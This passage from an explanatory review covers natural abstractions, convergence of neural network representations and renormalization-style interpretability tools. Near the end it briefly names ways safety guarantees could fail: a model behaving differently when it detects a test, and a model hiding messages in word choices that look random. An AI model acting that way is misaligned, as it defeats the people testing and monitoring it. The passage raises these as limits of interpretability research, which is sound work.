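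This replaces a claim about physics with a prediction about agents. The defensible version of the second premise is that a system determines its best summary once the measurements and interventions are fixed. The conversation left open whether two capable agents would end up with nearly the same measurements and interventions, which is a quantitative question.

### What a limited predictor keeps

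The case for the third premise is that no mind can store everything, and most minds need to predict similar things because only a little of what happens far away can affect them predictably. As of 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner knew of no theorem showing that training or natural selection favours natural abstractions.

They also pointed out that the existing theorems treat all the surviving information as one lump. A gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature T can both be read off many patches of the gear, but so can any mixture aω + bT. One mind could store ω and T while another stored two mixtures of them. Both would hold the same information, but no quantity stored by one would match a quantity stored by the other. The hypothesis requires most minds to settle on roughly the same separate concepts, and the mathematics does not yet show that they must.

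Training may also fail to find a useful summary. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each of which has to improve the predictions a little. One reader of *The Plan* estimated that finding a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant that probably depends on the training algorithm. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the estimate falls to about e^(50c). The reader's example of a solution without useful chunks is the parity of an unknown subset of bits. Parity can be an exact natural latent, as in the example of the strings divided into halves, so networks may be unable to learn some natural latents in practice.

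Evolution also works by small adjustments, and its results are only partly alike across species. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, but these neurons form a pinwheel pattern in only some animals. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote a survey of such cases which suggests that broad principles carry over between species while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and ecology.

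### Whether human concepts qualify

People often learn a new concept from one or two examples. This would be hard if they had to consider every possible way of grouping things, so they must share strong expectations about which groupings are likely. These expectations could come from the structure of the world, as the fourth premise requires, but they could also come from the brains, senses and culture people share, so agreement between humans is weak evidence about minds in general.

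The premise is least convincing for concepts about the mind. Another reader of *The Plan* argued that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, and that an AI built differently may have less use for them. The history of science also casts doubt on the premise, since physicists would not have needed centuries to arrive at energy and entropy if everyday human concepts already matched the best summaries of the world.

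These objections still allow a weaker premise, that different minds reach the same abstractions for concepts such as trees, cars and temperature. If that is true, interpretability researchers could expect to find many familiar concepts inside neural networks, but not necessarily human values.

### Early tests on simulations and networks

Wentworth originally planned to compute the abstractions in a simulated system and check whether networks and people use the same ones, though the exact calculation is intractable for large systems. He and Jeffery Andrade tried this on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. People easily pick out moving objects in it, such as the glider, a pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Wentworth said the attempt basically failed. He also tried to compute abstractions, in a certain local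 sense, inside an image-generating network, and reported that this worked quite well. He had not written up either experiment when Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed his work, so outsiders could not judge how well the second had worked or why the first had failed.

In 2025 Wentworth called the question of how a network encodes the structure of its environment "wide open". He would like a method that lets researchers find how networks store this structure without knowing the structure beforehand. They could then train networks on real-world data and extract the natural abstractions from them.

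Other researchers have more directly tested feature universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features. The older results that Chan, Lang and Jenner collected are mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, and language models of many sizes contain components that continue repeated patterns. But Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some features appear in one network but not another. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, and found that the networks learned different representations even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order.

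### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested it by checking whether different models place the same data points close together. More capable language models matched larger vision models more closely. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) extended the comparison to a broad set of models and found that the representations shared by vision and language models also reflect fine distinctions in human judgments.

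*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applied a typical test to 12 language models and 17 vision models. The test uses 1,024 images, each paired with a text. A vision model processes the images and a language model processes the texts. For each item, the researchers find its ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many are the same. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between items instead of only the nearest neighbours.

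In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in how researchers had used such measures. Scores between unrelated representations depend on how many units each layer has. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deep models. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and if the scores were independent random noise, the best would be about three standard deviations above the average. They corrected for both problems by comparing each score with what chance would produce, which researchers can estimate by repeatedly shuffling how images and texts are matched. The agreement about near neighbours remained significant, but most of the evidence for agreement in the overall pattern disappeared. They proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which covers only local neighbourhoods.

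Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) later showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself make global agreement disappear. Its absence after correction therefore doesn't settle whether global agreement exists.

These tests all measure how similar models' representations are, but two models with similar representations could still use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests how models use them. For every word, it finds the direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. The directions in different models mostly match after a single rotation, which leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model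 that handles both images and text. The second model changed its answer about which object was in that region, but not its answers about other regions.

This is the best evidence so far for the fifth premise, because the concept was recoverable and still worked after the transfer. But the method starts from a list of words or image classes that people chose, so it can show that two models share human concepts but cannot find concepts people have no word for.

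### Shared data and shared architecture

Convergence between networks might have little to do with natural abstractions. People choose to photograph and write about many of the same things. A vision model and a language model could both learn the concept of a car because people care about cars. Most of these networks also have similar designs, which could contribute to the convergence.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) shows how much design can contribute to similarity between models. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random parameters. A high CKA score is therefore no evidence that two models have learned the same thing. Among the trained models, agreement was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where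 the models' reasoning failed.

Comparisons between images and text are less prone to this problem. Two untrained language models can agree without having learned anything because they receive the same sentences, but there is no reason to expect an untrained vision model to group photographs the way a language model groups their captions. Human choices about what to record still influence these comparisons. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. Wentworth's hypothesis doesn't depend on that inference, but it does require the shared structure to come from the world rather than from the people who recorded it.

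AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet it acquired some human chess concepts. Human data therefore cannot explain every case of convergence. But chess is a small domain with rules that people invented, and its concepts may be much easier to converge on than those of everyday life.

A better test would separate what is redundant in the world from what people choose to record. In a simulation, an experimenter can know the natural latents in advance. Networks with different architectures could learn from different sensors in the same simulated gas, first from raw measurements and then from measurements with captions that always mention one marked molecule. If natural abstractions drive convergence, the networks should agree about temperature with or without captions. They should instead agree about the marked molecule once captions are added if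 convergence comes from shared human data. Untrained copies would show how much of the agreement comes from architecture alone.

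## Renormalization as a way to interpret neural networks

Renormalization might help researchers interpret a single network even if other networks learn different features. An image classifier reduces thousands of pixels to a few outputs layer by layer, discarding most of the detail. This looks like repeated coarse-graining, and physicists first asked whether networks renormalize their inputs. More recently, researchers have asked whether they can renormalize the network itself to find out which of its internal details matter.

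### Layers as renormalization steps

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) compares Kadanoff's block spins with restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network. Each machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. Each joint state has an energy E(v, h) and a probability proportional to e^(−E(v, h)). Training adjusts E until the visible units have nearly the same distribution as the data. Researchers built deep networks by training one machine and then using the values of its hidden units as data for the next.

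The mapping uses the blocking rule B from Kadanoff's renormalization step. If the data have probabilities proportional to e^(−H(v)), Mehta and Schwab set

B(h, v) = e^(H(v) − E(v, h)).

H then cancels from the sum over old spins, so the block spins have exactly the distribution of the hidden units. But H cancels for any E, including that of an untrained machine with random weights. Training matters only for the further condition that B add up to one over all h, which holds when the machine reproduces the data perfectly. A rule that sets each new spin by a coin toss also meets this condition, even though the new spins then contain no information about the old ones.

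Mehta and Schwab also trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples of the two-dimensional Ising model, slightly above its critical temperature. They penalized connections to keep them sparse, but gave the network no information about which spins were neighbours. Each hidden unit still ended up connected to a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer as Kadanoff's blocks do. The top 25 units were enough to reconstruct the large-scale pattern of a sample. This resembles renormalization but does not demonstrate a flow, because the evidence is the shape of the patches rather than a measured change in couplings. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) compared one trained layer with one renormalization step on the Ising model, and found similar patterns but also important differences.

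*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) objected that renormalization makes sense only after someone has specified what to predict. A liquid's temperature is nearly all anyone needs to predict whether it will burn a finger, but that depends on the question as well as the liquid. A restricted Boltzmann machine learns the distribution of its data without any specified prediction target. An early version of the paper also claimed that the mapping was invalid and offered a counterexample. *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (Schwab and Mehta, 2016) replied that this claim came from a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's procedure.

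Lin and colleagues' toy model of images shows that the broader objection still holds despite that reply. In the model, coefficients y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on describe the statistics of a class of images, with later coefficients describing finer variation. Averaging blocks of b × b pixels, with a suitable rescaling, multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). After three steps with b = 2, y₀ is 64 times larger and y₂ is 64 times smaller. A classifier can therefore ignore y₂ if the classes differ in y₀, but if they differ only in y₂, coarse-graining removes the information the classifier needs. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's blocking rule avoids this problem by specifying that information about distant spins should be kept.

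The dispute is now mostly of historical interest. Restricted Boltzmann machines proved hard to scale up, and modern systems seldom use them.

### What a coarse-graining tool would do

Greenspan and colleagues call their research agenda scale-aware interpretability. They distinguish implicit coarse-graining, which happens inside a network as it learns or runs, from explicit coarse-graining, which an analyst's tool applies to the trained network. The explicit kind should match the implicit kind, since otherwise the tool would group things that the network treats as different.

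Their clearest implicit example is the diffusion model, a common type of image generator. Its designers add noise to pictures in small steps and train a network to reverse each step. Noise removes textures and edges first and the overall composition later, so the noise level acts as a scale. In experiments that Greenspan and colleagues describe, researchers added noise to data and had a model remove it. Beyond a critical amount of noise, the probability of recovering the original class dropped to zero. Language models also represent slowly changing information, such as the topic or speaker, and fine details of grammar. But nobody trains them on an explicit sequence of scales, so the right scale is less clear.

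An explicit scheme needs four inputs:

- a set of features computed from the network's inputs, weights or activations (the values of its internal units)
- a notion of scale, with a cutoff between fine and coarse
- an observable to preserve, such as accuracy on a task or a measure of deceptive behaviour
- an error budget, which limits how much the observable may change

A renormalization scheme for a neural network should return a smaller set of features, a ranking of them by their effect on the observable, and a bound on the effect of everything it dropped. Because the analyst has to choose the observable, the scheme meets Lin and colleagues' demand for a stated target. Which features are relevant then depends on that choice. For example, merging the features for two physicists may be harmless if the observable is whether the model writes a grammatical sentence, but not if it is whether the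 model gives the right birthplace.

The main existing tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. When researchers lengthen the list, a general feature often splits. In Greenspan and colleagues' example, a "scientist" feature becomes separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. With a longer list, the autoencoder can reduce its approximation error by using separate entries for names that appear often, instead of one entry for all scientists.

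Going from the long list to the short one looks like coarse-graining. But a renormalization step computes the coarse description from the fine one, whereas researchers usually train the two lists separately. Separate training runs can produce different features even on the same data, so there may be no rule that converts one list into the other. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders partly address this by training nested lists together, and their shortest lists tend to learn the coarsest features. Greenspan and colleagues caution that the length of the list is a setting of the tool and probably not the network's own scale.

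### A flow in very wide networks

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, come closest to a true renormalization flow. They start from infinitely wide networks, whose outputs are sums of independent components. Component k has a variance λₖ before training, and for many real datasets λₖ falls off as k^(−1−α) for some constant α. After training on P examples with a noise level κ, the network reproduces on average a fraction

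λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of component k of the function it is trying to learn. Take λₖ = 1/k², so that α = 1, and P/κ = 10,000. The network then reproduces 99% of component 10, 50% of component 100 and 1% of component 1,000. It has barely learned the components far beyond the hundredth, so an analyst can remove them with little effect on its average output.

Each renormalization step removes the components with the highest k and then renumbers the rest to fill the original range. Because λₖ follows a power law, rescaling the components to match returns the equations to their original form. A step that cuts the range by a factor ℓ changes the basic theory only by multiplying P/κ by ℓ^(1+α). With α = 1, halving the range and rescaling has the same effect as quadrupling the data. A network trained on few examples can therefore lie on the same flow as one trained on many.

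Finite width and some changes to the training objective make the components interact. The theory classifies these interactions as relevant or irrelevant, and for the networks it covers, they matter less as the dataset grows. A fixed point without interactions describes the large-data limit. Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace the single exponent y that physicists would use for the interactions with a "scaling interval", because each component interacts with all the others and the components come in discrete steps. They relate this interval to how fast errors fall as the dataset grows.

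This is an actual renormalization flow, with removal, rescaling and a fixed point. But it applies to networks near the infinite-width limit, with only weak interactions. It also discards components of the network's output, and these need not correspond to features a person could name.

### Broader data and a common distribution

*Abstraction requires breadth* (2024), by Carlo Orientale Caputo, Matteo Marsili and colleagues, uses a different step, which extends a representation to cover a broader set of data. Repeating this step leads to a single fixed point, a distribution of internal states that does not depend on the data. In tests on stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which were far smaller than current language models, the statistics of the deep layers moved closer to the predicted distribution as the training data became broader.

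The theory describes a flow, but the experiments don't repeatedly transform one network. They compare networks trained on different datasets with the flow's predicted endpoint, and show only that the networks resemble it. Approaching a common distribution also doesn't mean that the networks learn common features, because two networks can have identical statistics while their units represent different things.

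### Merging neurons during grokking

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, coarse-grained a trained network. They studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only later learns to answer new ones. Their network had two layers of weights and 500 hidden neurons, and it learned addition modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a clock with 97 hours. In all 30 runs, accuracy on unseen sums reached 99% after 170 to 182 passes through the training data.

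The neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues had to construct a distance between them. They treated the total squared weight of each neuron as its spin. The coupling between two neurons is the second derivative of the training error with respect to their spins, which is large when the neurons respond to the same inputs and affect the same outputs. They then used a standard method from graph theory to place the neurons on a line, with strongly coupled ones close together. The closest pairs had couplings 2.1 times as strong as the most distant pairs, while a random order showed no trend. Some decline is expected because the method searches for an order that places strongly coupled neurons close together, so a better control would shuffle the couplings and run the search again.

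Next, they merged adjacent neurons into 250 blocks and added up the couplings between each pair of blocks. They averaged the couplings separately for nearest and next-nearest neighbours, and compared the two averages before and after the merger for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Near the grokking transition, the merger multiplied differences between networks by 1.57 in one direction and 1.62 in another. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives exponents y of 0.65 and 0.69, from which they computed five critical exponents. Direct measurements differed from these five values by 1.2% to 9.7%. For example, the correlation-length exponent is 1.44 when computed from the merger and 1.40 when estimated directly.

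The agreement is striking, but it depends on several choices. One is the rescaling, in which Chen and colleagues describe each block by the average spin of its two neurons. Using the sum instead would divide every block coupling by four and change the growth factors to 0.39 and 0.40, so both directions would count as irrelevant. Physicists choose the rescaling so that the system returns to a fixed point, but the study reports no fixed point. The fit is also very local, because the published weighting formula gives five of the 65 combinations about 97% of the weight. One of the relations behind the exponents also assumes short-range interactions, whereas couplings in this network only halve from one end of the line to the other.

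The study therefore shows one coarse-graining step with local growth rates, which resembles part of a flow. It also doesn't identify anything an interpretability researcher could discard, because the method would need directions that shrink, and both measured directions grow under the published choice of rescaling.

### Which physical conditions networks meet

**Distance.** Pixels and words have positions, but hidden neurons in an ordinary layer do not. A layer of 500 neurons can be reordered in about 10¹¹³⁴ ways without changing the network's output, as long as each neuron keeps its connections. An analyst therefore has to construct a distance between neurons. It can be based on coupling strength or similarity of response, but different definitions may produce different blocks.

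**Locality.** Renormalization needs a notion of distance, and interactions must weaken as distance grows. Nearby pixels tend to be related, and the early layers of many image networks combine only small patches, but locality is weak or absent inside the networks discussed here. The couplings in the grokking network decline by only about half with distance, and in Peraza Coppola and colleagues' theory every component interacts with every other. In a language model, a word can directly affect the processing of another word thousands of places later. Wilson's reason for keeping only the short-range couplings therefore does not apply to these networks.

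Renormalization needs a scale, and neural networks have too many candidates, including noise level, variance, text length and network depth. Greenspan and colleagues expect that a single natural scale, if one exists, will combine several of these. The noise level of a diffusion model is the best counterpart to a physical scale so far, because it has a definite order from fine to coarse and the network is trained across a range of noise levels.

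Most proposals leave out the rescaling condition. Cutting a list of features from 10,000 to 1,000 shortens it but gives no way to compare the new description with the old one as members of the same family. Greenspan and colleagues write that the principles for rescaling in neural networks are "currently unknown". The very wide networks are an exception because their variances follow a power law, which determines how to rescale. If the variances fell exponentially, or had a sharp break at some component, the same rescaling would not restore the original equations.

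Fixed points exist in the theories of very wide networks and of broader data. Nobody has shown that a large language model has one, and Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks must have one. They would stop coarse-graining at the level where they measure the behaviour of interest, since going further would eventually leave only noise. Stopping there is sensible for an analyst, but it gives up the usual argument for universality in physics.

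### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice, while random noise of the same size usually doesn't change the answer. Fine detail that is irrelevant on average can therefore still change the answer in the worst case.

Random and adversarial changes of the same size can have very different effects on a single unit that adds up n pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every value changes by a small amount ε with a random sign, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about ε√n. If an attacker matches each sign to the weight, the sum moves by εn. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker moves the sum about 388 times as far.

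Fine details may also carry real information. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, then labelled them with that class. The images looked mislabelled to people, but a new network trained only on them still classified ordinary images far better than chance. It had learned to use subtle patterns that people ignore but that do correlate with each class. A coarse-graining based on human vision would discard these patterns.

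Calling a parameter "irrelevant" in the physics sense gives less assurance here than the word suggests. The short summary of a gas fails if someone selects one of its rare exceptional microstates. Likewise, an irrelevant parameter has little effect on the large-scale statistics of a whole system, but this does not limit what one carefully chosen configuration can do. Some parameters are also "dangerously irrelevant", meaning that they shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list these among the ways their approach could fail.

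Ranking components by variance can also discard a component that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a component of a network's activations usually varies by about 0.01, and the output changes by ten times as much. Dropping the component changes the output by about 0.1 on typical inputs, but if an attacker can push the component to 1, the output moves by 10. A worst-case bound therefore has to combine the output's sensitivity with the largest change an attacker could make to the component. Similarly, a language model could hide a message in word choices that look random and don't affect the apparent meaning.

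### Bounded error instead of strict renormalizability

Greenspan and colleagues want separation of scales, with a guarantee that changes confined to the discarded features cannot move a chosen observable by more than ε. This needs neither critical exponents nor a fixed point, and they do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics. The retained features would have to screen off the discarded ones, much as a mediator screens off the parts of a system in Wentworth's theory, but some error would be acceptable.

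This answers the objection that networks lack the full structure of a spin lattice, but not the objection from adversarial examples, because the bound still has to cover the worst case. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound is more achievable than a strict one. It would limit the discarded features' influence under a given distribution of inputs. It could show that a fault is rare in ordinary use, but the distribution can be changed by an attacker or by a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

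They propose to begin with a toy model whose data have a known hierarchy, then build a general tool for real networks. They expect rigorous guarantees first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and accept that these may weaken in realistic settings or require too much computation for the largest systems. An early experiment could search for the most damaging change within the discarded features of a small network and compare its effect with ε. An effect larger than ε would refute the proposed bound, but a search that finds none would not prove it, since a better search might.
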